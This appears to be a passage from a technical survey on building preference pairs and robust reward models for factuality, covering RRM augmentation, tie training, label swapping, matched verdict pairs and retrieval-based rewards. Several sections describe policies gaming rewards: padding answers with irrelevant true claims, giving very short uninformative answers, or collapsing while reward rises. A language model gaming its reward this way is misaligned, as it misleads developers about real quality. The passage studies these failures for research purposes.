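*RRM* (robust reward model) creates extra pairs by putting existing answers under the wrong prompts. It assumes that any feature of an answer that doesn't depend on the prompt, such as length or bold text, is an artifact that should not affect the preference. Only these artifacts are left under the wrong prompt, so the extra pairs can teach a model to ignore them.

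The recipe shuffles the dataset twice, which gives every example two random partners. Suppose the South Pole question, with the short Amundsen answer chosen and the long Scott answer rejected, gets two partners. One asks for the capital of Australia and the other for the author of *Middlemarch*. Each has a short correct answer (Canberra, George Eliot) and a long wrong one (Sydney, Charlotte Brontë). The six answers make fifteen pairs under the South Pole question:

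| Pairs under the South Pole question | Number | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Amundsen–Scott | 1 | Amundsen, as before |
| Amundsen–Canberra, Amundsen–Sydney, Amundsen–Eliot, Amundsen–Brontë | 4 | Amundsen |
| Scott–Canberra, Scott–Sydney, Scott–Eliot, Scott–Brontë | 4 | Scott |
| Canberra–Sydney, Canberra–Eliot, Canberra–Brontë, Sydney–Eliot, Sydney–Brontë, Eliot–Brontë | 6 | Neither |

An answer that belongs to the prompt is labelled as better than one that doesn't, even if it was originally the rejected answer. When neither answer belongs to the prompt, the target probability is 0.5.

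If a long answer counts as 1 and a short one as 0, the difference between winner and loser in the original pair is −1. The four extra pairs that Amundsen wins add −2, because two of the borrowed answers are long, and the four that Scott wins add +2, so the eight cancel. The six undecided pairs exert no pull at first, so the average pull on length across all 15 pairs falls from −1 to −1/15. Across the whole dataset, the decided extra pairs also cancel for any other feature that doesn't depend on the prompt, because each answer wins four of them under its own prompt and loses four under other prompts.

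*RRM* offers a proof that training on the enlarged data leaves no causal link between artifacts and the label. This conclusion is too strong because the original pairs stay in the data, and length still predicts the label within them.

The full recipe would also make the dataset fifteen times as large. To avoid this, the researchers first trained an ordinary reward model and ran it on a random half of the extra pairs. They kept a pair only if the model's probability was at least 0.2 away from the target, so the dataset grew from 700,000 pairs to only 2.4 million. This is difficulty filtering again, and it favors pairs in which a cue misleads the first model. The chosen answer was the longer one in about 60 per cent of the original pairs, but in the final data chosen answers were shorter on average than rejected ones.

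Lu and colleagues later reran the method on 70,000 of the same pairs as a baseline for their own method. The original model reads both answers together, but they used a scalar reward model and penalized any difference in score between tied answers. The table shows RewardBench accuracy (%) without and with the extra pairs.

| Experiment | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
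| *RRM*, 9 billion parameters | 97.8 / 96.5 | 51.5 / 65.6 | 78.5 / 83.9 | 94.6 / 90.6 |
| *RRM*, 2 billion | 96.5 / 97.2 | 42.5 / 49.0 | 72.7 / 72.7 | 72.3 / 70.1 |
| Lu and colleagues, 9 billion | 96.4 / 97.2 | 63.4 / 68.0 | 89.7 / 81.0 | 82.9 / 91.4 |
| Lu and colleagues, 2 billion | 97.8 / 96.4 | 54.8 / 57.2 | 83.2 / 68.9 | 66.2 / 79.5 |

Only Chat Hard improves in all four rows. Reasoning fell in the original experiments and rose in the reruns, while Safety did nearly the opposite. Even the Chat Hard gain is ambiguous, because about half of the rejected answers in Chat Hard are off-topic, as are the borrowed answers in the extra pairs. The models may have become better at matching answers to questions without becoming much less sensitive to artifacts.

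The evidence on length is clearer. When the original 9-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 answers, the average length of its picks fell from 2,992 to 1,770 characters, and their length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 40.5 to 62.8 per cent. The undecided pairs contributed little, since leaving them out in a separate test with DPO lowered the win rate only from 52.5 to 51.7 per cent.

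Misleading pairs are a problem for this recipe, which treats the rejected answer as acceptable because a language model usually wrote it for that prompt. Four of the fifteen pairs above therefore train the model to score the Scott answer higher than a borrowed one. That is defensible when the borrowed answer is a remark about Canberra, but it makes little sense when the rejected answer is also off-topic, because it then fits the prompt no better than the borrowed answers do.

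Dropping those four pairs isn't a good solution, because they offset the length differences in the other eleven. Without them, the differences add up to −3, an average of −0.27 per pair, which is about four times as large as the average over all fifteen.

The undecided pairs also have a drawback. One of them trains the model to have no preference between "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" whenever the question is about something else. *RRM* raises the same concern about safe and unsafe answers. It suggests filtering the extra pairs with rules that could cover safety, style and factuality, but does not test this.

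### Equally good answers in both orders

A developer can also keep the prompt and write a second good answer to it. The short Amundsen answer could go with this one: "The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen led the first party to reach the South Pole, arriving with four companions on 14 December 1911." Both are correct, so the pair is a tie. In tie training each of the two answers is equally likely to get the label "chosen". For a gap $g$ between the scores, the average loss over the two orders is

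$$\text{loss} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1+e^{-g}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1+e^{g})$$

The loss for a tie is lowest when the score gap $g = 0$, so a tie has no effect on a model that already scores the two answers equally. The more the scores differ, the more strongly training on the tie pulls them together.

In the linear model used earlier to explain reversed biases, the weight on length settled near −0.55 with 29 per cent adversarial pairs, low enough to rank a correct long answer below a short one with a subtle error. Adding ties between a long and a short answer changes the result as follows.

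| Ties per 100 training pairs | Weight on length | Gap on the misranked pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.55 | −0.15 |
| 23 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 50 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| 100 | −0.2 | +0.2 |

About one tie for every four pairs is enough to stop the misranking in this invented case. The bias never quite disappears, though, because the ties only counteract it and the pairs that cause it are still in the data.

Adding many ties slows training, so it helps to know which ones to keep. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) derive how much each tie would reduce a model's reliance on cues. Some ties would increase it, because correcting the weight on one cue can disturb the weights on others. Computing a tie's effect exactly requires knowing which features are cues and how the loss curves around the trained model.

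Their cheaper rule needs only the scores. Train a model on the original pairs, score both answers in every candidate tie, and keep the ties with the largest gaps in either direction. If the differences in cues follow a normal distribution with the same shape as in the training data, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to

$$g \times \tanh(g/2)$$

A tie with a gap of 2 should then help about 76 times as much as one with a gap of 0.2.

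They tested the rule on a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, trained with DPO. In one task the model recommends one of two hotels. The better hotel depends mainly on price, distance and stars, but seven other details, such as the age of the building, also predict it during training. In the test those details point to the worse hotel. Adding 500 randomly picked ties gave 74.6 per cent accuracy, and adding the 500 with the largest gaps gave 92.1 per cent. In the other task the safe answer usually had more emoji during training and fewer in the test. Accuracy was 59.3 per cent with the random ties and 68.4 per cent with the selected ones. On both tasks, 500 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. In a separate test with a small neural reward model on artificial data, 500 selected ties beat 500 random ones by about 7.5 points.

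The ties in these experiments were equal by construction, since deleting emoji or replacing the age of a building leaves everything relevant unchanged. Lengthening a factual answer, however, can introduce errors that break the tie. If a writing model expands the Amundsen answer and gets the date wrong, a good reward model will score the long version lower, and the large gap will put that pair near the top of the selection. Choosing pairs by gap therefore concentrates false ties, just as difficulty filtering concentrates wrong labels. Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct reliable ties and how many to use.

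### When the rejected answer is right

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, found many unintended ties in their preference data. They wanted a language model to answer questions about a small collection of documents from memory. After training it on text about the documents, they built preference pairs with a reference answer as chosen and the model's own answer as rejected.

This recipe collects natural errors with little effort, but only if the model makes errors. On QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories and articles, a judge model rated about two thirds of the rejected answers as agreeing with the reference. In one pair, both responses give the correct answer, that a man alone in a ruined city finds the Chrysler Building hollow and meaningless, but the chosen response is 76 words long and the rejected one is 116. On AToKE, a test about facts that change over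 time, such as which club a footballer plays for, 85 per cent of the rejected answers were correct.

In such pairs DPO lowers the probability of a correct answer because of its style. Yamamoto and Kawahara keep the label when the rejected answer is wrong and swap the labels when it is right. If $p$ is the share of pairs whose rejected answer is wrong, each swapped pair gets the weight

$$w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

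The method assumes that chosen and rejected answers differ in style by the same amount in every pair. With $p = 0.4$, the rejected answer is wrong in two pairs out of five and correct in the other three, and $w = 0.4/0.6 = 2/3$. In this example, each pair pushes the model one unit towards the reference style, and each pair with a wrong rejected answer also pushes it one unit towards the right facts.

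| Treatment of the three pairs whose rejected answer is right | Push towards the reference style | Push towards the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the labels | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 |
| Drop the pairs | 2 | 2 |
| Give each a random label, as in tie training | 2 on average | 2 |
| Swap the labels at full weight | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 |
| Swap the labels at weight 2/3 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2 |

Dropping the tied pairs leaves two that still favor the reference style. Labeling the ties at random leaves the same initial push toward that style, but the ties counteract it as it grows.

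The results on AToKE are strong. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three language models.

| Model | Rejected answers that were wrong | Before preference training | Standard DPO | With swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.8 | 88.5 | 73.8 | 98.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2 | 84.4 | 48.5 | 89.0 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 73.4 | 68.4 | 67.3 | 91.6 |

Standard DPO seriously damaged the two models whose rejected answers were mostly right, but barely damaged Gemma, whose rejected answers were mostly wrong. We would expect this pattern if penalizing correct answers caused the damage.

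The evidence from QuALITY is much weaker. The method raised accuracy there from 56.2 per cent to 59.2 at best, compared with 57.3 for correcting only for length. Keeping only the pairs with a wrong rejected answer, without any swaps, gave at most 56.8. But over three training runs the method averaged 58.6 at its best point and only 56.8 at the end, and one run finished below the starting accuracy. Anyone using the method would need a good rule for when to stop training.

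The difference in style also did not cancel in practice. The average answer on QuALITY grew from 28 words to 200 at the best point, towards the length of the original rejected answers. On AToKE, 18 per cent of Llama's answers were longer than 1,000 words, mostly because they repeated a sentence or two. The cancellation applies only to the average gradient at the start of training, and the difference in length varies a good deal between pairs, which violates the method's main assumption.

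The weight also depends heavily on the judge. When the judge saw only the question and the two answers, it marked about 11 per cent of the rejected answers on QuALITY as wrong. When it could read the story as well, the figure was 33 per cent. The weight would be about 0.12 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Worse, some answers with real errors would have become chosen answers in the first case. (The stricter score also falls when an answer misses a nuance or strays from the wording of the story, so not all of the extra 22 per cent contain a falsehood.)

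Yamamoto and Kawahara trained language models directly, without a separate reward model. The calculation also holds for a Bradley-Terry reward model at the start of training, but the method would work poorly for most planted-error datasets. If 95 per cent of the rejected answers are wrong, as intended, each of the remaining 5 per cent gets a weight of 19. A single Scott answer that the judge missed would count as a chosen answer nineteen times over. Deleting the few correct rejected answers, or treating them as ties, looks much safer.

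### Changing only the verdict

In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) come close to building pairs that need no balancing. They train a language model to check the facts in long answers. The model splits an answer into claims, searches for evidence when it is unsure, and labels each claim "supported" or "unsupported". The researchers looked for cases in which the model had found enough evidence but still given a wrong label. They used the model's full record of each case as the rejected answer, and a copy with the wrong labels corrected as the chosen answer.

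Suppose a rejected record contains the claim that Scott led the first party to the South Pole, a search result with both arrival dates, and the label "supported". The chosen version is identical except that the label is "unsupported", so a reward model can't use length, tone or authorship to tell the two apart. The error also occurred naturally, so the text contains no traces of an instruction to make a mistake.

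The label itself is the one remaining cue. If every correction replaced "supported" with "unsupported", the model could get every pair right by rejecting every claim. The team therefore included corrections in both directions, with 405 of the 794 pairs correcting a false "supported" and 389 correcting a false "unsupported".

They also changed the DPO loss to count only the words that state a verdict. Text before the first corrected label has the same probability in both versions, so it would cancel anyway. Later text doesn't cancel exactly, because the model predicts it from preceding text that has a different label in each version.

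After training on these pairs, one model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, wrongly accepted 34.2 per cent of unsupported claims, down from 38.5 per cent. Its F1 score averaged over the two labels rose from 71.8 to 72.3. Two other models also accepted fewer unsupported claims, and their F1 scores did not fall. These gains are small compared with those from the earlier stage, in which the models imitated 1,447 worked examples. That stage cut the same error from 89.2 to 41.6 per cent for Qwen3-8B. Zheng and colleagues report no comparison with ordinary, unmatched pairs, so we cannot tell how much the matching itself contributed.

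A scalar reward model gives one score to a whole answer, so it has no verdict words to single out. Shared text and corrections in both directions would still work. For example, "Roald Amundsen" could beat "Robert Scott" as the answer to who led the first party to the South Pole, and lose to it as the answer to who led the second. The effects of the names' features then cancel exactly, whereas the borrowed answers in *RRM* leave a fifteenth of the pull. Shen and colleagues' RAM and ROM pairs have this form. Training on them made a language model's answers more useful but hardly any more factual, so removing the cues doesn't by itself supply the facts.

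### Without writing new wrong answers

PRISM, the method in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, trains a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. It takes its rejected examples from correct solutions. Suppose the steps are "Amundsen arrived on 14 December 1911", "Scott arrived on 17 January 1912" and "So Amundsen led the first party." PRISM can use the last step as the rejected alternative to the first. Both steps are true and come from the same writer and the same solution, but the last one is out of place at the beginning.

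This expanded about 26,000 training pairs to roughly 220,000 with no new human labels. On PRMBench, a test of step scoring, the share of wrong steps that the model accepted fell from 69.3 to 47.1 per cent. Matched pairs without the later steps lowered it only to 60.6 per cent, and the extra steps with an ordinary loss, which judges each step separately, lowered it only to 67.0 per cent. Most of the gain therefore seems to require both the pairs and the later steps.

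However, the share of correct steps that the model rejected rose from 4.3 to 12.7 per cent. Part of this increase may come from training it to reject true statements. The method is also of little use for a reward model that scores whole answers, because a conclusion stated immediately is a poor first step but can be a good answer.

The causal decomposition method of Lu and colleagues leaves the pairs as they are and adds a term to the loss, in which $s$ is their decoder's error in reconstructing the prompt from an answer:

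$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\Big(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} + k\,(s_{\text{chosen}} - s_{\text{rejected}})\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $k$ sets the strength of the extra term. If the chosen answer reflects the prompt better than the rejected one, the extra term is negative, and the reward model must produce a wider gap to reach the same loss. If the rejected answer reflects the prompt better, the pair contributes less to the loss.

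The decoder's error was lower for an original answer than for a longer or more flattering rewrite in 87.7 per cent of cases. It was lower for the chosen answer than for the rejected one only 48.7 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Lu and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the decoder adds something the labels don't contain, but it also means that the decoder's error doesn't indicate which answer is correct. They acknowledge that the decoder may reward an answer that is on topic and false. In their test on rewritten answers, the new reward model preferred an on-topic answer to an equally polished one that drifted off topic 64.2 per cent of the time, up from 50.0. So the method mainly improves the model's ability to tell on-topic answers from off-topic ones, which off-topic pairs already teach.

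### Cues that belong to the right answer

All these methods assume a developer can change the cue without changing how good the answer is. That assumption holds for bold text and emoji, and mostly for length, but not for honest hedging.

Historians have long doubted Robert Peary's claim that he reached the North Pole in 1909. If a question asks whether he did, "Peary claimed to, but the evidence is disputed" is a good answer, and "Yes, on 6 April 1909" is not. The two answers can't be matched by removing the hedge from the first, because it would then make the same mistake as the second. A near-identical pair has the same problem, since the words that express doubt are what make the answer correct.

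*RRM* makes the general argument that if an artifact and real quality always occur together in the training pairs, no amount of data can show which one the labels are based on. Developers usually fix this by adding pairs in which one appears without the other, but no such pairs exist for disputed questions.

Forcing a balance anyway can lower the reward model's accuracy. Suppose the model can't check the facts in some group of pairs, and the hedged answer is the better one in 70 per cent of them. It can rank 70 per cent of these pairs correctly by preferring the hedged answer, but only 50 per cent if it has learned to ignore hedging. Giving hedges a fixed bonus would cause a different problem, because a language model trained on the reward would soon start to hedge on settled facts, for example by saying that Amundsen *may* have reached the South Pole first. The reward model needs to prefer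 hedging on disputed questions and disfavour it on settled ones. That means keeping the cue and sorting the questions, which requires someone to know which questions are settled.

None of the experiments above measured hedging. The closest measured case is safety, where the right answer to a harmful request is often a refusal. Refusals look alike across prompts, so a method that discounts whatever doesn't depend on the prompt may discount them too. In the reruns of *RRM*, accuracy on Safety fell by 8.8 points for the larger model and 14.3 for the smaller one. Lu and colleagues' own method lost 1.5 and 4.2 points, although they had switched off the extra term for the most extreme pairs to protect refusals. In the original *RRM* experiment, the larger model gained 5.4 points on Safety, so the loss isn't inevitable.

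A model can also learn to use a cue whose average difference is zero. The linear model learned to penalize length even after a balanced first step. Yamamoto and Kawahara say their method has no guarantee against this sort of leakage and relies on short training instead. Ties counteract the cue throughout training, which is a good reason to include some even when the averages look right.

### A checklist for building pairs

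- Check that the rejected answers are wrong before training on them. On AToKE most were right, and standard DPO cut Llama's accuracy from 88.5 to 73.8 per cent.
- Give the checker the source document if there is one. On QuALITY this raised the share of rejected answers marked wrong from 11 to 33 per cent.
- Where possible, make the rejected answer a copy of the chosen one with only the error changed, and include corrections in both directions. *EAVer* used 405 pairs of one kind and 389 of the other, so that no single verdict could satisfy them all.
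- When borrowing answers from other prompts, recount the cues after every filter. Leaving out the four pairs that the Scott answer wins makes the remaining pull on length about four times as strong.
- Add ties for the cues that are left. Confirm that both answers are correct, then prefer the ties with the largest gaps, which raised accuracy on the hotel task from 74.6 to 92.1 per cent.
- Watch what the repair does to everything else. Swapped labels made answers on QuALITY seven times as long, and PRISM tripled the share of correct steps that its model rejected.
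- Leave a cue alone if removing it would make a good answer worse. Refusals are the measured example, with losses of up to 14 points on Safety in the reruns of *RRM*.

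## Does a more robust reward model produce a more truthful model?

Most of the results so far measure how well a reward model ranks existing answers. Better ranking helps a chatbot's users only if the language model then makes fewer false statements, which isn't guaranteed. Malik and colleagues tested reward models in their two main uses, best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning, and got very different results.

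### Choosing the best of sixteen answers

Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak language model, wrote sixteen answers to each prompt in seven existing tests, and each of 113 reward models picked one per prompt. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of its picks. Of the benchmark's six domains, Factuality scores correlated most strongly with that quality.

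This is weaker evidence about truthfulness than it seems, because only one of the seven tests, PopQA, mainly tests factual knowledge. Five of the others cover mathematics, coding, reasoning and following instructions, and the sixth compares general quality. PopQA was also one of the two tests with a relatively low correlation. Malik and colleagues point out that PopQA results also correlate less with the other tests, so the low correlation may be due to PopQA itself. Another possibility is that many reward models haven't learned the obscure facts it covers.

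Best-of-N sampling also can't select an answer that the language model never writes, so if none of the sixteen answers names Amundsen, no reward model can pick one that does. The team chose a weak generator because stronger ones were right so often that the reward models had few wrong answers to reject. A better reward model may therefore help less with a strong generator.

### Training against the score

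The team then used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The best-of-16 column covers a different set of tests, so its numbers aren't comparable with those in the last column.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
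| Tulu base, training data includes the Tulu pairs | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu base, deliberately mislabelled pairs | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu base, Skywork pairs only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 8B Instruct base | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

A very bad reward model does harm, but above a modest benchmark score, higher scores brought no further gain. Among the nine models in the first row, the correlation between the benchmark score and the PPO result is about −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models.

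The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and picked the best answers, but training with the top-scoring one raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5. The reward models had picked from answers the Tulu model wrote before training, so they evidently ranked those well. The problem probably starts once training changes what the policy writes. Weakening the penalty for drifting from the starting model did not remove the gap.

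The Skywork results are relevant because that collection includes OffsetBias. Reward models trained on Skywork pairs alone produced worse policies than those trained on Tulu pairs, probably because PPO used prompts from the Tulu collection. Adding the Skywork pairs to the Tulu pairs raised benchmark scores, but the resulting policies were only about as good as those from Tulu pairs alone.

### Why optimization is harder on a reward model

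If the language model gives an answer with probability $p$, a batch of $N$ samples contains it with probability at most $Np$, so best-of-16 sampling can make any answer at most sixteen times as likely. The ideal solution for reinforcement learning, given in the first section, has no such limit. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value in these PPO runs, a reward advantage of one point over another answer multiplies the odds between the two by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million.

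A strange answer might start with a probability of one in a million and score one point above all the ordinary answers. Best-of-16 sampling would return it at most sixteen times in a million, but under the ideal solution it would become about 485 times as likely as all the ordinary answers together. Real training stops far short of this and can reinforce only answers that the policy samples. Still, a reward model used for training must score rare answers accurately, and a benchmark of ordinary answers hardly tests that.

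Robustness to such answers may also help mainly late in training, as it did with Adv-RM. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each setup, so such a benefit would not show up in their results.

### Right verdict, wrong reason

A reward model may also fail in training because it ranks ordinary answers correctly for bad reasons. A judge might prefer "Roald Amundsen, in December 1911" to the long Scott answer only because it is concise. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, call this spurious correctness and measure it in judges that write out their reasons:

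$$\text{spurious correctness} = \frac{\text{right verdicts whose reasons don't match the reference}}{\text{all right verdicts}}$$

Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference reasons. In most cases it was first given the correct label, and for one dataset it combined human reviews. It then checked whether each judge had identified the same decisive difference between the answers. The table shows the percentage of spurious correctness on three benchmarks. The last column shows the average score on eight tests for a Qwen3-8B policy trained with that judge, compared with 53.9 before training.

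| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 59.0 | 36.7 | 62.4 | Collapsed |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.0 | 20.1 | 36.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 46.9 | 29.0 | 45.7 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 29.2 | 14.6 | 26.9 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 11.7 | 3.4 | 6.9 | Not tested |

The verdicts of RRM-32B and the untrained Qwen3-14B differed in accuracy by at most 0.6 points on every benchmark. The two policies trained with these models both earned steadily rising rewards during training, but only the one trained with Qwen3-14B improved on the tests.

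Training a judge only on its verdicts made its reasons worse. On HelpSteer3, accuracy rose from 74.1 to 75.5 per cent, but spurious correctness rose by almost seven points. R-Align rewards the judge only when the verdict is right and another model, GPT-OSS-120B, finds that the judge's reasons match the reference. With this change, accuracy reached 76.3 per cent and spurious correctness fell. StepFun, where several of the R-Align researchers work, describes a similar addition in its 2026 technical report, *Step 3.5 Flash*. The addition improved results by 0.5 to 3 per cent on every benchmark over 200 training steps.

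Lai and colleagues report that a policy's average score correlates only weakly with its judge's accuracy (0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark) but strongly with the share of cases in which the judge gives both the right verdict and matching reasons (0.92 to 0.96). Much of this difference comes from the one collapsed policy. The paper gives averages for six policies, excluding that one. Among these six, the stricter measure is still the better predictor, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.92, but accuracy is also useful, at 0.65 to 0.81.

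The eight tests cover mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and conversation, and none measures how often the policy produces false statements. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, comes closest. The best policy scored 60.3 on it, slightly below the 60.9 it started with. The gains came from the conversation tests. A scalar reward model writes no reasons, so examining written reasons can't detect its shortcuts. Even a judge's written reasons may not show what determined its verdict.

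### What a reward model cannot recognize

To prefer true answers for good reasons, a reward model without access to sources must already have learned the relevant facts or be able to work them out. Suppose it can recognize the true answer to 60 per cent of questions and guesses on the rest, so that it ranks 80 per cent of pairs correctly. Training on pairs whose false answer is always more detailed could teach it to choose the less detailed answer whenever it can't recognize the true one. It would then rank every pair correctly in a test built the same way, but still only 80 per cent in a test where the more detailed answer is true half the time. The 20-point gain on the first test would come entirely from using detail as a sign of falsehood.

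Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They trained reward models based on Llama 2 7B to label answers to quiz questions as correct or incorrect. In each training set, half of the answers to familiar questions were correct, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were all correct in one set and all incorrect in the other. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's scores drifted towards "correct" and the second's towards "incorrect", regardless of whether the answers were right. The models had learned to fall back on the label that answers to unfamiliar questions had in training.

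Each preference pair contains a chosen and a rejected answer to the same question, so this exact default can't separate the two answers. The analogous default would be a surface cue such as length or tone.

A cautious reward model can nonetheless make a language model more truthful if the language model is free to say less. Kang and colleagues trained two reward models to score biographies and plot summaries, with +2 for each true fact and −3 for each false one. Under these scores, adding a claim raises the expected score only if the claim is more than 60 per cent likely to be true. One reward model learned from GPT-3.5's answers, which often contained true details that the reward model couldn't verify, and it greatly overrated answers on unfamiliar subjects. The other learned from answers sampled from Llama 2 7B, the model it was built on. Subjects unfamiliar to this reward model were then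 also unfamiliar to the model writing the answers, so most answers on those subjects had low scores, and the reward model learned to score them cautiously.

| Share of facts that are true | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47% | 45% |
| Trained with the standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Trained with the cautious reward model | 64% | 80% |

The two trained policies stated about the same number of true facts, but the one trained with the cautious reward model stated far fewer false ones. When asked about an obscure puppet show, this policy said only that the show was a series of short films with puppets, while the original model invented a yellow dog and its owner.

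Caution may not explain the whole difference, because the cautious reward model was also trained on text much closer to what the policy wrote. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model works better when it matches the policy. Whatever the cause, the cautious reward model would help much less with a forced choice between "Roald Amundsen" and "Robert Scott", where there is nothing to leave out.

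### Looking the facts up

Checking answers against documents can get around the limits of the reward model's knowledge. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) compares several rewards for training Qwen3-8B. The reward it proposes, binary retrieval-augmented reward, is 1 if a checking model finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise.

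| Reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | Win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| Judge of general quality, no documents | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| VeriScore, which checks each claim | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| Binary, based on contradictions | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

The judge without documents made long answers less truthful. In one example, correcting a factual error raised its score for the answer by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. But the judge rated general quality, so these results are not a fair test of a reward model trained specifically to reject errors.

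The policy became more truthful mainly by saying less. Its biographies averaged 13.6 claims, down from 30.0, while correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, it declined to answer 55 per cent of the questions. When it had to answer, its accuracy was 20.6 per cent, compared with 20.2 before training. Although the documents improved the reward, the policy learned when not to make a claim and gained almost no knowledge.

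The binary reward also gives full marks to an answer that makes no checkable claims. If the penalty for drifting from the starting model was too weak, the policy learned to write very short, uninformative answers. The reward can also be wrong when its sources are wrong. If the search returns the museum leaflet that credits Scott, the correct answer, Amundsen, contradicts it and scores 0.

Counting supported claims creates another problem, as Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. When they asked an early version of their model who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney and then recited correct facts about immigration law. To prevent this, they added a bonus for answers that a judge prefers to the original model's:

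$$\text{reward} = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \times (\text{1 if the judge prefers the answer, 0 if not})$$

Here $T$ is the number of claims and $F$ is the number that a web search supports. Rewarding support and detail without the bonus raised the share of supported claims in Llama-3.1-8B's answers from 45.0 to 74.5 per cent, but another judge preferred the new answers only 36.9 per cent of the time. The main version, which has the bonus but no extra reward for detail ($\lambda = 0$), raised the share to 68.1 per cent, and the judge preferred its answers 54.4 per cent of the time.

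A later replication is much less encouraging. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) reran five methods, including this one but not the binary reward, and none of the published results held up in full. When they applied all five methods to the same base model, none significantly beat it on any of four tests, except for two results on long answers.

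In the rerun of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' method, the share of supported claims in biographies rose only from 35.8 to 36.9 per cent. The rerun can't refute the original result, because it used only a tenth of the original training steps and updated only a small set of added weights. In the shared comparison, 36 per cent of the biographies contained true claims irrelevant to the question, and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by about 18 points. Amatya and colleagues also found that removing irrelevant claims lowers measured precision by 4 to 15 points for all the methods that write long answers, so part of any gain on such measures may come from padding with true statements.

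### What checking costs

The original VeriScore program takes about two minutes to check an answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reduced this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel, but they needed 32 H100 processors for checking and another 40 for training and generation. Chen, Asai and colleagues store up to ten web pages per prompt in advance and check the whole answer at once. Their method is two to four times as fast as checking claim by claim, with the checking model running on eight H100s.

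Another option is to use documents only to label training data. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro check claims by web search, then trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict Gemini's labels from the internal activations of Gemma-3-12B. A reward from the probes costs about a ninetieth as much as one from Gemini. The complete system made 58 per cent fewer false claims, but only 10 of those 58 points came from the trained policy making fewer errors. The rest came from a monitor that flagged doubtful claims and had the model correct or retract them.

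The probes don't use documents, so they too depend on what the network has learned. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accepts this limit. It argues that checking statements against retrieved documents is too slow for large-scale training, and instead rewards a policy for keeping its statements consistent with what its base model has already learned.

### Which studies measured truthfulness

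A study can only link robustness to truthfulness if it measures both the reward model's judgement and the final model's statements.

| Study | Test of the reward model | Test of the final model's truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues (OffsetBias) | Ranking accuracy | None |
| Bukharin and colleagues (Adv-RM) | Ranking accuracy and resistance to attack | None, only general quality |
| Malik and colleagues | Ranking accuracy | PopQA for best-of-N; only an average over nine tests for PPO |
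| Lai and colleagues | Ranking accuracy and reasons | None |
| Shen and colleagues | Ranking accuracy | Human ratings of factuality |
| Kang and colleagues | Predicted against actual scores | Share of true facts |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues | None | False claims and wrong answers |
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues | None | Share of supported claims |
| Amatya and colleagues | None | Supported claims and correct answers |
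| Prasad and colleagues | Accuracy of the probes | False claims |
| Yamamoto and Kawahara (style-debiased DPO) | No separate reward model | Correct answers |

Factuality barely rose in Shen and colleagues' experiment. Kang and colleagues got a much larger gain from a reward model that had learned to score unfamiliar claims conservatively. Neither team used deliberately inserted errors. Hong and colleagues did in *Cooper*, but they tested the final model only in mathematics.
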